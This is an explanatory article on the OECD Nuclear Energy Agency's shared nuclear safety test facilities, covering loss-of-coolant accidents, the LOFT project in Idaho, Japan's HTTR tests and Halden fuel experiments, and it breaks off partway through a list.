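# Internationally shared nuclear safety test facilities and the joint projects of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency

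## Why countries share nuclear safety tests

Internationally shared nuclear safety test facilities are research reactors, laboratories and large rigs where several countries pay for experiments on nuclear accidents and share the results. Most of this sharing goes through the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), a Paris-based OECD body that organises nuclear co-operation among its member countries. The sharing began in 1958 with a small reactor at Halden, Norway. Since then, NEA members and their partners have completed nearly 60 joint safety projects, on subjects from broken cooling pipes and molten fuel to fires in plant rooms.

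Engineers cannot stage a serious reactor accident at a real power station, so they have to experiment on reactor parts and models, which are expensive.

### How a reactor loses its cooling

In a water-cooled reactor, the uranium fuel is made into ceramic pellets and stacked inside long, thin metal tubes called cladding, which hold in the fuel's radioactive products. Bundles of these tubes make up the core, which sits inside a thick steel vessel. Pumps push water through the core to remove its heat. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, high pressure keeps this water liquid. It flows through loops of pipe to steam generators, where it boils a separate supply of water, and the steam drives the turbine. In a boiling-water reactor, the water boils in the core and that steam drives the turbine. A strong, sealed building called the containment surrounds the vessel.

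Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction within seconds, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Its fission products (radioactive elements such as iodine and caesium that form as the fuel is used) continue to decay, and at first they release about 6 or 7% of full power. For a plant with 3,000 megawatts of thermal power, that is about 200 megawatts, and a day later it is still more than ten megawatts. The core therefore needs water long after shutdown.

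In a loss-of-coolant accident, a break lets the reactor's cooling water escape. The classic case is a main pipe that breaks completely and spills water from both ends. The pressure collapses, much of the remaining water flashes into steam, and the fuel heats up. An emergency core cooling system then has to refill the vessel, using high-pressure pumps, tanks that discharge when the pressure drops, and low-pressure pumps. The water must reach the fuel in time because hot cladding can burst, and it reacts with steam, which leaves it brittle and produces hydrogen. Regulators therefore limit how hot the cladding may get and how much of it may oxidise. According to the NEA's *Main Benefits from 30 Years of Joint Projects in Nuclear Safety* (2012), the need to prove that emergency cooling would respect those limits led to the largest nuclear safety research programmes in history. After the 1979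 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which began with a small leak, researchers turned to small breaks as well. These unfold more slowly and involve a wider mix of processes, such as water circulating without pumps and steam and water separating in horizontal pipes.

If cooling fails for long enough, a reactor can have a severe accident, in which the core is heavily damaged or melts. The melt can collect at the bottom of the reactor vessel. At Three Mile Island, about 20 tonnes did so, but the vessel did not fail. If the melt gets through the steel, it erodes the concrete below. Hydrogen may burn, and fission products may escape from the containment. The "source term" is the amount, chemical form and timing of the radioactive material that an accident releases.

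### Why nobody tests a whole plant

*An Account of the OECD LOFT Project* (Fell and Modro, 1990), a history of accident experiments in a small purpose-built reactor in Idaho, explains the problem with testing a nuclear plant's emergency systems at full scale. Covering the whole range of possible accidents would take too long and cost too much. The results would also apply to only one design, while plants differ from one another and designers keep changing them. Even a successful test could ruin the plant, because the emergency systems are there to protect people and may do that perfectly without preventing serious damage to the plant itself.

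What engineers do instead, as Fell and Modro describe it, has four steps.

Researchers begin with separate-effect tests, which are experiments on a single component or physical process. For example, to study how emergency water rises back up through overheated fuel, a laboratory can build a bundle of electrically heated rods at or near full size, flood it from below and record how fast each part cools. Because the rig contains only one piece of the plant, full scale is affordable and damage to the piece matters little. The researchers then use the measurements to build a mathematical model of that process.

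Engineers then join the component models into a system code, a computer program that calculates how a whole plant behaves during an accident. The code divides the vessel and pipes into many small volumes and calculates how water, steam and heat move between them over time. Engineers keep several whole-plant models, each with its own simplifications and for a limited range of accidents.

The next step is the integral test, an experiment on a whole system in which the processes interact as they would in an accident. Almost all rigs for loss-of-coolant tests use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and all are smaller than a plant. The main rigs in NEA projects have about 1/300 to 1/48 of the plant's volume.

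Finally, engineers apply the checked code to the real plant to show that its emergency systems keep the consequences within design limits in the accidents the plant was built to withstand.

Applying a rig's results to a plant is uncertain because scaling down does not shrink every property by the same factor. A rig with the plant's full height but a hundredth of its volume, heating power and break area takes about as long to empty as the plant, since emptying time is roughly volume divided by outflow. The accident therefore runs at its true speed. But the rig's diameter is a tenth of the plant's, so it has ten times as much wall per litre of water through which heat can escape. Fell and Modro report this problem with the Idaho reactor, which lost relatively more heat than a power plant would, enough to matter in slow accidents.

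They require calculations for the rig and the plant to show the same physical processes, with about the same influence on events. Failing that, someone must argue convincingly that the code handles the difference. This condition is sensible but slightly circular, because the plant calculation comes from the code being tested. A process that the code leaves out will be missing from both calculations. Matching tests in rigs of different sizes offer better protection because they can reveal an effect that grows with size. The NEA (2024), summing up a week of webinars on its joint projects, called such tests "irreplaceable" for this purpose. However, they require several rigs, which few countries have.

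### Why the checkers should be other people

Fell and Modro add that the groups that supply the data and the models should be independent of the groups that validate and use them. They give little argument for this, though one is easy to make.

A system code contains many adjustable quantities, so a modeller who has already seen the measured temperature curve can usually find settings that reproduce it, and may do so without realising that two errors are cancelling each other out. Such a match is weak evidence that the code will be accurate for a power plant, where there is no measured curve to fit. Rig operators also have an interest in finding that their rig resembles a plant, as code developers do in finding that their code is right. An outside team that knows only the starting conditions and must commit to a prediction before seeing the result (a blind calculation) has far less opportunity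 to mislead itself. For the same reason, Fell and Modro want modellers to build codes from separate-effect tests and keep the integral tests for checking them, and they particularly value predictions for facilities that are new to the code.

Sharing a facility also has a benefit apart from money. When a dozen countries receive the same data, analysts in each can test their own computer codes against it. These checks are only partly independent, however, because one of the most used rigs, the PKL loop in Germany, belongs to Framatome, which builds reactors.

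Cost is still the reason that people in the field give most often for sharing tests. Severe-accident experiments are especially expensive because the rigs must survive extreme conditions and radioactive material needs strict control. According to the NEA's 2012 report, each interested country recognised that it could not pay for them from its own budget alone. Fell and Modro add that every country with reactors needs its own people who can judge a safety argument, and that working on a shared experiment is a good way to train them. These accounts come from insiders, who are likely to favour co-operation. But the United States proposed sharing the Idaho programme in the early 1980s after paying for it itself for years, which is decent evidence that the costs were a burden even for the richest member.

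### The NEA, its safety committee and the joint project

The NEA dates from 1 February 1958. Its Director-General, Magwood (2026), reported in *Developing the Workforce of Tomorrow* that it had 34 member countries in January 2026, one of them suspended, and that these countries operate about 82% of the world's nuclear capacity. National regulators remain responsible for licensing and inspecting reactors.

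Regulators and researchers in the NEA use the Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations (CSNI) to agree on what safety research they need. According to the NEA's *CSNI Operating Plan and Guidelines*, the committee's task is to support "maintaining and advancing the scientific and technical knowledge base" of safety. An older article, *International cooperation in nuclear safety and licensing*, describes its aims as widening the body of data that regulators can draw on and bringing about international consensus on important safety issues. Many of the people involved come from technical support organisations, expert bodies such as Germany's GRS that do research and assessment for a nuclear regulator.

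A joint project is a research programme under NEA auspices, paid for by the organisations that choose to join it. The projects are separate from the CSNI's own programme of work, although the committee reviews proposals for them. An organisation called the operating agent runs the facility and carries out the experiments. Regulators, technical support organisations, research institutes, power companies and reactor builders take part. In 2012 the average project lasted four years and had about a dozen participating countries.

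The first three undertakings were larger. Halden, from June 1958, was a joint programme at an experimental heavy-water reactor in Norway. Dragon, from April 1959, built and ran a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United Kingdom until the mid-1970s. Eurochemic, a European company, started in July 1959, built and operated a plant in Belgium for reprocessing used fuel, and stopped in 1975. National industrial programmes later took over this kind of work. Countries began sharing again in the early 1980s, this time because governments were finding it hard to keep up their national safety research without outside support.

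By 2026 nearly 60 safety projects had been completed, and the combined duration of joint projects was about 400 years, according to Adorni, Bajorek and colleagues (2026) in *NEA Advanced Thermal-Hydraulic Experiment for Nuclear Analysis and Safety (NEA/ATHENA) Framework*. The first figure may overstate the number of separate efforts, because the list in the NEA's *Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects* enters each renewal as a new project. PKL alone appears four times under its own name. Grouping the phases together leaves about three dozen distinct efforts. In January 2026 Magwood counted 30 major joint projects in progress across everything the NEA does, including radioactive waste, radiological protection and education. The comparable total in NEA News' *NEA joint projects* (2011) was 21, of which 17 concerned safety.

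The safety projects fall into these subject areas:

| Subject | What the projects study | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Behaviour of used or overheated fuel and its cladding | Studsvik Cladding Integrity Project, Sweden, since 2004 |
| Cooling circuits | Water and steam in the vessel, loops and steam generators | PKL, Germany, 2004–2020 |
| Containment and fuel pools | Mixing of gases, hydrogen, cooling of stored fuel | HYMERES, on hydrogen, 2013–2020 |
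| Core melt | Molten fuel inside and below the vessel | RASPLAV, Russia, 1994–2000 |
| Source term | Release and chemistry of fission products | Behaviour of Iodine Project, Canada, 2007–2018 |
| Past accidents | Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi | Benchmark study of Fukushima Daiichi, 2012–2018 |
| Ageing and failures | Wear of materials, databases of plant events | Common-cause failure data exchange, since 1994 |
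| Fire | Spread of fire and smoke between rooms | PRISME, France, 2006–2022 |
| People and organisations | Operators, control rooms, working methods | Halden's human and organisational project, since 2021 |
| Gas-cooled reactors | Loss of forced cooling | LOFC, Japan, since 2011 |

### Three ways of sharing

Most often, one country opens a facility it already has to members who pay. At Halden, for example, the reactor was Norwegian, and organisations in 19 countries jointly financed the programme, as World Nuclear News' *Opportunities from Halden closure discussed* (2018) describes. The host gets help with its running costs, typically about half the cost of the programme. The other members get data without having to build anything, and a say in which experiments to run. The host still owns the facility and can close it.

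Alternatively, several hosts can take part in one programme. SETH, an NEA project of 2001–2006, used PKL to study the cooling circuit and PANDA, a Swiss rig, to study the containment. A newer project, SYSTHER, held its first meetings in October 2025 with three operating agents (Framatome, LUT University in Finland and the French research organisation CEA) and five facilities between them, according to the NEA's *Strengthening thermal-hydraulics research in nuclear safety*. The FIDES-II framework goes further, putting a set of fuel and materials experiments in different reactors under one governing board (Nuclear News, *OECD NEA meeting focuses on irradiation experiments*, 2025). Having several hosts makes it easier to arrange matching tests at different scales, and the programme does not depend on a single rig. Adorni and colleagues, a group of NEA staff, regulators and researchers, propose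 organising all research on reactor cooling this way because they consider stand-alone projects "no longer sustainable" now that major facilities have closed. They leave the governance and funding of the new model to be settled later.

The third arrangement is for an international body to own the facility. Eurochemic, a company that countries set up together, came close to this. It ran its own plant, but the plant reprocessed fuel and did not test accidents. The main example today is the European Union, which has its own research laboratories. Under this arrangement, no single host government controls the facility, but the members have to agree on what it is for and keep paying for it.

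## Accident tests in a working reactor: the LOFT project

The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT), at the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, was the main loss-of-coolant rig that used nuclear fuel instead of electric heaters. It was used for 44 experiments between 1976 and 1985. The United States ran the first 36 alone. The last eight were part of the OECD LOFT Project, with which NEA members resumed sharing test facilities.

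### The reactor and its change of purpose

In 1962, the US Atomic Energy Commission planned LOFT as a single experiment. Operators would run a small reactor at full power, let its cooling water escape with no emergency system to replace it, and measure the consequences as the core melted.

The plan to melt LOFT's core soon became outdated, as commercial reactors reached about 3,000 megawatts of heat and designers added emergency cooling systems to prevent melting. *Review of LOFT Large Break Experiments* (Modro, Aksan and colleagues, 1989) dates the change in LOFT's mission to May 1967. The new mission was to test whether emergency cooling worked and to supply data for checking system codes. Regulatory hearings in 1972–73 made this work more urgent, and testing began in 1976.

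LOFT produced up to 50 megawatts of heat. Its cooling circuit had a volume of 7.6 cubic metres, compared with 347 at Trojan, the Westinghouse plant it was modelled on. That is a scale of about 1:46, usually rounded to 1:50. The core had 1,300 fuel rods of normal thickness but only half the normal length, about 1.7 metres. One working loop, with pumps and a steam generator, represented three of the plant's four loops. A second loop represented the fourth. It had dummies in place of a pump and steam generator, and ended in fast-opening valves that imitated a broken pipe. When the valves opened, steam and water rushed into a tank that reproduced the back-pressure of a containment. Staff could also replace the central fuel assembly with a special one, which later made it possible to destroy some fuel without losing the rest of the core.

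### Large breaks turn out cooler than expected

The first two tests with nuclear heat, in December 1978 and May 1979, simulated a complete break of a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor vessel. In the first, at half power, the cladding heated up to 516 °C, much as predicted. Five and a half seconds after the break, water unexpectedly rewetted the fuel throughout the core. In the second, which started from typical power-station conditions, the cladding peaked at 641 °C, with the same early cooling. The American licensing limit for cladding temperature is about 1,200 °C.

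Modro and colleagues attribute the cooling to a short period when more water entered the vessel than left it. At first, liquid water poured out of the break. After about 3.4 seconds it began to boil as it left, and the steam restricted the outflow. The pumps were still pushing liquid water into the vessel from the unbroken side, and the surplus flowed up through the core. The code used for the prediction had overestimated the outflow by as much as 120 kilograms a second and had calculated that the water in the core would stand still.

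A third test, in June 1982, was a good check on this explanation. The operators stopped the pumps almost at once and disconnected their flywheels so the pumps could not coast. This time there was no upward surge, and the cladding reached 804 °C.

It was less clear whether the surge would help a real power station. The thermometers were attached to the outside of the cladding, where they could act as cooling fins. British analysts calculated that they made poor contact with the cladding and cooled before it did. Modro and colleagues compared their readings with separate tests and with temperatures inside the fuel. They concluded that the early cooling was real but that the readings still needed a correction, which nobody had settled. LOFT's core was also short and sat low in its vessel, which made it easy to rewet. *Analysis of LOFT loss-of-coolant experiments L2-2, L2-3, and L3-0* judged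 the same cooling likely in a large plant, and the 1989 review tends to agree. Fell and Modro, writing a year later, thought it probably less significant there. Modro co-wrote both the review and the later paper, so the disagreement was not simply between American and British analysts.

The May 1979 test came six weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over LOFT, then reviewed its priorities and decided that licensing rules already covered large breaks with a margin. It wanted more research on small breaks and slow accidents, in which operators have time to help or make things worse. About 25 of the remaining American tests studied these. One pair of tests showed that, with a break in a cold leg, the reactor could lose more water if the pumps were left running than if they were stopped early.

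### From a national reactor to a shared one

LOFT cost about $50 million a year, no matter how few experiments it ran. In July 1980, the NRC's outside safety advisers recommended closing it after fiscal year 1982 unless the nuclear industry took it over. A special review group then supported testing into 1983, but no further. The group saw little reason to run tests that would damage fuel in LOFT, because the reactor lacked the instruments for them and contamination would make it more expensive to dismantle.

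Several countries already had bilateral agreements with the NRC and engineers on the LOFT staff. In early 1982, the LOFT team toured possible partner countries to see whether more such agreements could keep the reactor going. It found plenty of interest, but partners negotiating separately had no way to agree on one programme or set up an organisation to run it. The US Department of Energy therefore asked the NEA to form a consortium. The NEA's steering committee discussed the proposal in April, experts worked out a programme in Paris and Munich over the summer, and by October there were enough pledges to go ahead.

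| Contributor | Pledge in October 1982, $ million |
|---|---|
| West Germany | 5.0 |
| Japan | 5.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.0 |
| Italy | 2.5 |
| Sweden and Finland | 1.0 |
| Switzerland | 0.7 |
| Austria | 0.3 |
| **All foreign members** | **19.5** |
| United States, for the programme | 50.2 |
| United States, for decommissioning | 21.5 |
| **Total** | **91.2** |

Fell and Modro print the American pledge as $55.2 million, but only $50.2 million fits their total of $91.21 million.

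The foreign members therefore paid 21% of the budget, or 28% excluding decommissioning, which the United States would have had to pay for anyway. The American pledge also included $22.5 million already committed to a test left over from the national programme. Excluding that as well, the foreign members paid 41% of the new money. Their $19.5 million was far less than the $35 million that the Americans had proposed in July, and would have kept LOFT going for less than five months at its old rate of spending.

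France supported the continued use of LOFT but did not join. The European Commission could get a seat for its own laboratory only if all the Community's members took part. Spain joined in September 1984, contributing $0.75 million. Each signatory had one seat on a management board, which set the programme and budget, and one on a technical review group. The Department of Energy was the operating agent, and its contractor in Idaho, EG&G, ran the tests. Each member could also send up to three specialists.

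The board first met on 9 February 1983, and the first test took place eleven days later. Members had almost no say in the first three tests, which the Americans had already prepared, but had much more influence on the later ones.

| Test | Date | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-FW-1 | 20 February 1983 | Steam generator loses its water supply | Releasing hot water and pumping in cold removed the heat |
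| LP-SB-1 | 23 June 1983 | Small hot-leg break, pumps stopped early | Core stayed under water |
| LP-SB-2 | 14 July 1983 | Same break, pumps run for almost 50 minutes | Core stayed under water |
| LP-02-6 | 3 October 1983 | Large break, American licensing case | Cladding peaked at 567 °C |
| LP-LB-1 | 3 February 1984 | Large break, British licensing case | Cladding peaked at 988 °C |
| LP-SB-3 | 5 March 1984 | Small cold-leg break, no high-pressure pumps | Core uncovered, then recovered |
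| LP-FP-1 | 19 December 1984 | Large break with late emergency cooling | 8 of 22 test rods burst |
| LP-FP-2 | 3 July 1985 | Central fuel assembly left to overheat | Fuel partly melted |

### Small breaks and the codes

The two hot-leg tests (LP-SB-1 and LP-SB-2) were meant to show whether operators should stop the main pumps after a small break in a pipe that carries hot water out of the vessel. Before the tests, analysts using RELAP5, an American system code, predicted that running pumps would keep steam and water mixed, so that a lot of water would escape and the core would be uncovered once the pumps stopped.

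In the reactor, steam and water separated in the horizontal pipe even with the pumps running. As the water level fell, the break began to release mostly steam, which carries away much less mass. The reactor lost almost the same amount of water in both tests, and the core stayed covered.

RELAP5 overestimated the water left in the reactor at the lowest point by a factor of about two when the pumps were stopped early, and underestimated it when they were kept running. It calculated the pressure well in both tests, so the pressure curve alone would not have revealed these errors. A later version treated the separation better and improved the first calculation, but not the second. SMABRE, a small Finnish code that ran much faster, did about as well as the large ones.

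Italy proposed LP-SB-3, the only small-break test in LOFT to uncover the core. It simulated an accident in which the high-pressure pumps fail and the break is large enough to drain the reactor but too small to lower the pressure quickly. The emergency tanks cannot discharge until the pressure falls, so the core can dry out before their water reaches it.

After 70 minutes, the water had fallen below the top of the core. The operators closed the break when the cladding reached 538 °C. At about 700 °C, they began the recovery by letting steam out of the steam generator's separate water circuit and feeding in fresh water. This cooled the generator's tubes, so steam from the reactor condensed inside them and the pressure dropped. The emergency tanks then discharged and wetted the core from the bottom up at about 0.7 centimetres a second. The test was good evidence that the tanks could work with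 so little pressure difference to drive them, which had been in doubt.

RELAP5 predicted the main events in the right order but at the wrong times. It calculated that the uncovered fuel would heat up faster than it did, because it missed some of the cooling by droplets and by water running back from the steam generator. The later version corrected the amount of water in the reactor but still overestimated how fast the fuel would heat up. Both versions also overestimated how much the emergency procedure would cool the core. This error is more worrying for a safety case because it makes the procedure look more effective than it is.

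### Two ways to copy a large break

The United States and Britain disagreed about how to make a small reactor behave like a large one. For test LP-02-6, the NRC reproduced the assumptions in American licensing rules as directly as LOFT's scale allowed. The pumps coasted down normally, the early surge of water occurred, and the cladding never got hotter than 567 °C.

The British wanted LP-LB-1 to represent the plant proposed for Sizewell in England. They thought LOFT exaggerated the early cooling, and chose conditions that would bring out the processes they expected to dominate in the full-size plant. The operators disconnected the pumps' flywheels and supplied half as much pumped low-pressure emergency water as in the American test. The cladding reached 988 °C after about 13 seconds. Water falling from above then cooled the upper part of the core. Emergency water had rewetted the whole core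 by 72 seconds, and no fuel rods burst.

Two tests of the same kind of break gave peak temperatures more than 400 °C apart. Neither temperature should be read as a forecast for a power station. The British test was harsher on the emergency cooling, which worked despite the reduced supply. However, the test's designers used computer calculations to work out what the full-size accident would look like, which brings back some of the circularity of using codes to relate a rig to a plant.

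Members later simulated the LP-LB-1 test with several codes. TRAC, an American code that could represent flow in three dimensions, calculated the peak temperatures very well but predicted that the core would rewet about 25 seconds later than it did. A later RELAP5 version gave early peak temperatures that were 100 to 200 °C too low. The results also depended on the analyst, including how they divided the reactor into small volumes, and different users of the same code got quite different answers.

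### The shortfall and Option 5

By the end of 1983, the project was short of money. Plans for instruments and for examining the fuel had pushed the expected cost towards $100 million. The review group cut this to $93.5 million, partly by dropping the examination of the damaged fuel, but the budget was $91.2 million and some of that was uncertain. No further countries had joined yet. Germany, Japan and Britain had counted on contributions from their nuclear industries that were slow to arrive, and Britain would pay only as much as the other two. This left $3 million in doubt until October 1984.

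EG&G offered a list of cheaper programmes. The first four options dropped or replaced at least one of the two planned fission-product tests, which several members particularly wanted. Under "Option 5", all the tests would go ahead, but EG&G would supply only the data and a quick first report, and the members would do the detailed analysis at their own expense. The board accepted Option 5 in February 1984.

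Option 5 balanced the budget mostly by moving costs out of it, as the review group recognised. But it gave the members a reason to work with the data, compare their codes and argue about the differences, which Fell and Modro count as one of the project's major achievements. It also left the checking to people who had not run the reactor. However, it delayed the analysis, and Britain's comparison of the calculations for LP-LB-1 appeared only in February 1989, five years after the test.

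### Who could have the codes

Members who were going to analyse the tests needed good computer codes, and most of them wanted the NRC's. The project agreement promised every signatory copies of the "computer programs used under this Agreement", which members took to mean the latest American versions, free of charge.

The NRC had shared earlier versions of its codes generously in return for users' comments. But developing the codes had taken longer and cost more than it expected, and the existing RELAP5 was clearly inadequate for large breaks. The NRC decided to release the improved RELAP5 and TRAC only under bilateral agreements that required the recipient to do a set amount of analysis in return.

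The board agreed to read the promise as covering only codes that were already freely available, but asked that every member who wanted a bilateral agreement be able to get one. The NRC agreed to speed up the negotiations, and by July 1984 the last members had their copies. The NRC kept control and obtained useful work in exchange. Nobody asked whether the clause also obliged Germany or Finland to hand over their codes.

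### Letting the fuel fail

Germany led the planning of the first fission-product test, LP-FP-1. The test was meant to burst 22 specially prepared fuel rods and follow the radioactive material that escaped from the gap between the pellets and the cladding. Operators abandoned the first attempt because an indicator wrongly showed that a valve had not opened. They tried again a week later, but gas that the first attempt had left in an emergency pipe pushed about 425 kilograms of water into the vessel too early. Only about eight rods burst, and some of the released material missed the instruments meant to catch it. Analysts later saved part of the experiment by using the TRAC computer code to reconstruct the flow.

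LP-FP-2 was the last test, so the team could go further than before. They built a central assembly of 100 fuel rods and 11 control rods, with an insulating shroud that would let the rods overheat while protecting the surrounding fuel. The test imitated a broken emergency-cooling pipe outside the containment, an accident that could release fission products directly into the environment. On 3 July 1985 the operators shut the reactor down and let the water escape. After 25 minutes, the cladding passed 1,830 °C, and its reaction with steam was producing much of the heat. The fuel stayed above that temperature for more than four and a half minutes, until emergency water flooded the core.

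The members soon realised that the damaged assembly was worth examining after all. France offered to cut it up, share data from its own reactor tests and pay some cash in return for joining the work. The board refused because moving the fuel would be expensive and the consortium had never accepted work in place of money. Instead, the existing members raised another $3.85 million, a third of it from the United States. Technicians in Idaho filled the assembly with resin, sawed it into slices and studied them.

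The control rods had burst and sprayed out silver, which dissolved the cladding at temperatures hundreds of degrees below its melting point. Metal had collected near the bottom, once-molten fuel and cladding formed a blockage in the middle, and loose pellets lay on top. The debris at Three Mile Island was arranged similarly. Steam could still pass through, and the emergency water eventually cooled the core.

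But the water had first made the assembly hotter. Before the flooding, too little steam had reached the hot metal to keep the reaction going at full speed. The emergency water supplied plenty. Several measurements support this account:

- **Hydrogen:** The reaction between metal and steam had produced about 1,020 grams of hydrogen, give or take 360. Only about 205 grams were in the collecting tank, which the operators had closed off before the flooding.
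- **Temperature:** Thermometers inside the fuel had shown no more than about 2,130 °C before the flooding. Some then rose to about 2,700 °C before they failed.
- **Fission products:** The assembly released 2 to 5% of its volatile fission products while heating up and another 14% or so during the flooding.

The estimate of total hydrogen is very uncertain, but even at its lower end, more than twice as much hydrogen was outside the tank as inside. Separate kinds of evidence agree, so the conclusion is fairly strong. It means that operators should expect a burst of heat, hydrogen and radioactivity when water reaches a badly overheated core. They should not hold back water for this reason, since the fuel would have gone on melting without it.

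The codes did much worse here than with the earlier tests. The main calculation of the accident left out the flooding and predicted less than half the measured hydrogen. One model of fission-product release predicted about 15 times too much before the flooding, while another came close to the measurements. Iodine seemed to have combined mainly with silver from the control rods, but a comparison of two sets of calculations found no hard evidence for this. The fuel was almost new. Its burnup, the energy already drawn from a given mass of fuel, was about a seventieth of what is typical in a power station, so it contained far fewer fission products.

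Fell and Modro consider LP-FP-2 the project's greatest success, which seems right. It is also the clearest case in which sharing the project changed the research. The American reviewers had seen little reason to damage fuel in LOFT, but the foreign partners regarded the fission-product tests as a main reason to join. The cancellation of later tests at another Idaho reactor also encouraged the team to make LP-FP-2 more severe.

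### What the members gained

Austria paid $0.3 million, about a third of one per cent of the budget, although it had decided not to use nuclear power. In its assessment in the 1990 account, Austria explained that neighbouring countries were still building reactors and that it wanted experts who could judge whether those were safe. LOFT gave it access to a broad research programme that it could not have run itself. Austria particularly valued the evidence on emergency cooling and the behaviour of a badly damaged core.

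The members as a group also valued having their own staff in Idaho, a say in the design of tests and direct evidence of how well their codes worked. All of them had reason to defend money already spent, but the list of failed predictions suggests that they did learn something new. Countries that had not paid also benefited, because they could use the cooling data that the project put into the CSNI's database for checking codes.

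The data needed careful handling because LOFT differed from a power station in more than its short core and high heat losses. Water could leak between parts of the vessel along paths not typical of a power station, and a leaking steam valve affected some slow tests. LOFT was therefore better suited to finding mistakes in a code than to showing directly what a power station would do.

The joint project gave LOFT about two and a half more years of experiments, followed by four years of analysis, but it did not save the reactor. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss-of-fluid Test (LOFT) Project* says the facilities were irreplaceable but that the project could not find a way to keep them.

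### A reactor test today: the HTTR in Japan

A current NEA project also stages accidents in a very different kind of working reactor, the High-Temperature Engineering Test Reactor (HTTR) of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency. The HTTR produces 30 megawatts of heat and uses helium for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Loss of Forced Coolant (LOFC) Project*, NEA experts singled it out in 2009 because no other member country had an experimental reactor of this type.

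In each test, the operators stop all three helium circulators and prevent the control system from shutting the reactor down. The rising temperature of the core makes the chain reaction die away. When the core has cooled enough, the reaction starts again, and the power settles at a low level. The purpose is to measure this behaviour and check whether computer codes can predict it.

The first test took place at 9 megawatts in December 2010. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the reactor stayed shut for ten years while its operator made safety improvements and waited for approval to restart. Two more tests followed in January 2022 and March 2024. One was run at full power, and the other at 9 megawatts with the system that cools the outside of the reactor vessel switched off. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *LOFC* reports that passive safety features stabilised the reactor in all three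 tests.

Seven countries share the HTTR project's budget of €3 million, a small fraction of what LOFT cost. The tests are designed to leave the reactor usable, so the partners do not have to pay for a new core or a long clean-up. They also use a complete gas-cooled reactor, whereas LOFT was a model of a much larger reactor, though a bigger gas-cooled reactor would still need its own calculations. The project's weakness is that it depends on one reactor. Testing could not continue elsewhere when that reactor stopped, and three tests took more than thirteen years. The partners have extended the work to March 2027 to compare their codes against one of the tests.

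## Fuel and control-room experiments at Halden

At Halden in Norway, researchers could measure what was happening inside a fuel rod while the reactor was running. Fuel rods in power stations are sealed tubes without instruments, so engineers mostly learn how a rod behaved by examining it afterwards, when it is cold and may have changed. Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) ran the reactor until deciding in 2018 to close it. The shared programme, which the NEA describes as a succession of three-year plans, covered fuel, reactor materials and the people who work in control rooms.

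### Measuring fuel inside the reactor

The reactor produced up to 25 megawatts of heat, less than 1% of what a large power reactor produces. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, slowed the neutrons and carried off the heat by boiling. The wide gaps between fuel assemblies in a heavy-water core left room for test rigs, with cables and pipes leading out through the reactor lid.

To measure temperature, technicians drilled a hole down the middle of the pellets and inserted a thermocouple, a pair of wires whose voltage depends on how hot they are. To measure gas pressure, they built small bellows into the end of the rod. As fission gas leaked out of the pellets, it squeezed the bellows and moved an iron core inside a coil. The coil's signal showed how far the core had moved, so no wire had to pass through the cladding. A similar sensor recorded changes in the rod's length.

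These readings are more useful when taken together and in real time. Hotter pellets, for example, release more gas, which conducts heat poorly and makes the pellets hotter still. Researchers examining the fuel years later would find the gas but could not tell how the temperature and pressure had risen together.

The heavy water in the Halden reactor was cooler and at lower pressure than the water in most power reactors, so for many tests the staff put the fuel rod in a pressure tube with a separate water circuit, or loop. They could set the loop's pressure, temperature and water chemistry to match a pressurised-water reactor, a boiling-water reactor or a Russian design. They could also cut a piece from a rod that had spent years in a power station, fit it with instruments and seal it again. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Halden Reactor Project*, developers of fuel codes used the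 resulting data extensively to check their calculations.

### The rod that lost its fuel

Regulators based their limits for loss-of-coolant accidents largely on tests with fresh fuel. Power companies have since kept fuel in their reactors longer, which raises its burnup. In the United States, a rod's average burnup may now reach about 62 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium (the unit for all burnups below). At high burnup, fission gas collects in the pores of the fuel pellets, and the pellets' outer rim turns into a porous, fine-grained material.

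Between 2005 and 2017, Halden ran 13 loss-of-coolant tests on used power-station fuel in the IFA-650 series. Once the pressure outside a fuel rod has dropped, the gas inside can make the hot cladding swell into a balloon and burst. Experts from regulators, power companies and fuel makers originally wanted to know how much broken fuel would slide into the balloon and whether the cladding near the burst would absorb hydrogen from the inside, but they did not ask about fuel leaving the rod.

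The fourth test took place on 25 April 2006. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Significance of the Halden IFA-650 LOCA Test Results* (2010) describes it in detail. The rod was about 50 centimetres long, with a burnup of 92 megawatt-days per kilogram of uranium. It sat in a pressure flask, surrounded by an electric heater that simulated the neighbouring rods in a fuel assembly. The reactor ran at low power so that the rod produced about as much heat as fuel does after a shutdown.

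The operators opened a line at the bottom of the flask and let the water escape. The cladding began to heat up at 3.5 °C a second. After almost four and a half minutes, the gas pressure inside the rod peaked at about 71 bar and started to fall, a sign that the cladding was swelling. The rod burst after 336 seconds. The report gives different temperatures for the burst, ranging from 770 to 790 °C.

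Thermometers near the top of the rod then showed a sudden drop, while one lower down showed a rise. The fuel, which was still producing heat, had fallen. The operators let the rod cool slowly instead of flooding it with water, which could have shaken the fuel out of place. A radiation scan later showed that about 19 centimetres of fuel were missing from the top. Some of it had collected in the balloon and some lay at the bottom of the flask. Part of the fuel had turned to powder, with grains about a twentieth of a millimetre across.

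The limit of about 1,200 °C is meant to keep the core in a shape that water can cool. In this test, fuel had left the rod at a temperature more than 400 °C lower. Halden used three other pieces of similar fuel:

| Test | Swelling of the cladding | What happened to the fuel |
|---|---|---|
| IFA-650.3 | Rod failed early, at a spot weakened by welding | Broke up but stayed in place |
| IFA-650.4 | Large, up to 62% | Broke up, and much of it left the rod |
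| IFA-650.5 | Small | Broke up, and a little left the rod |
| IFA-650.9 | Large | Broke up, and much of it left the rod |

The last of these tests, in April 2009, closely repeated the 2006 test at a higher target temperature. It made it unlikely that the 2006 result was due to chance. It used the last piece of this fuel, so Halden could not repeat the test again.

### How typical was the rod?

The NEA's safety committee, the CSNI, asked its fuel specialists what the results meant for regulation. Many of their doubts concerned how far the rod differed from one in a power station:

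- **Burnup:** The figure of 92 was well above licensed levels. The porous, fine-grained material made up more than 42% of the fuel. The French power company EDF had found only 4% and 7% in two rods with burnups between 72 and 82.
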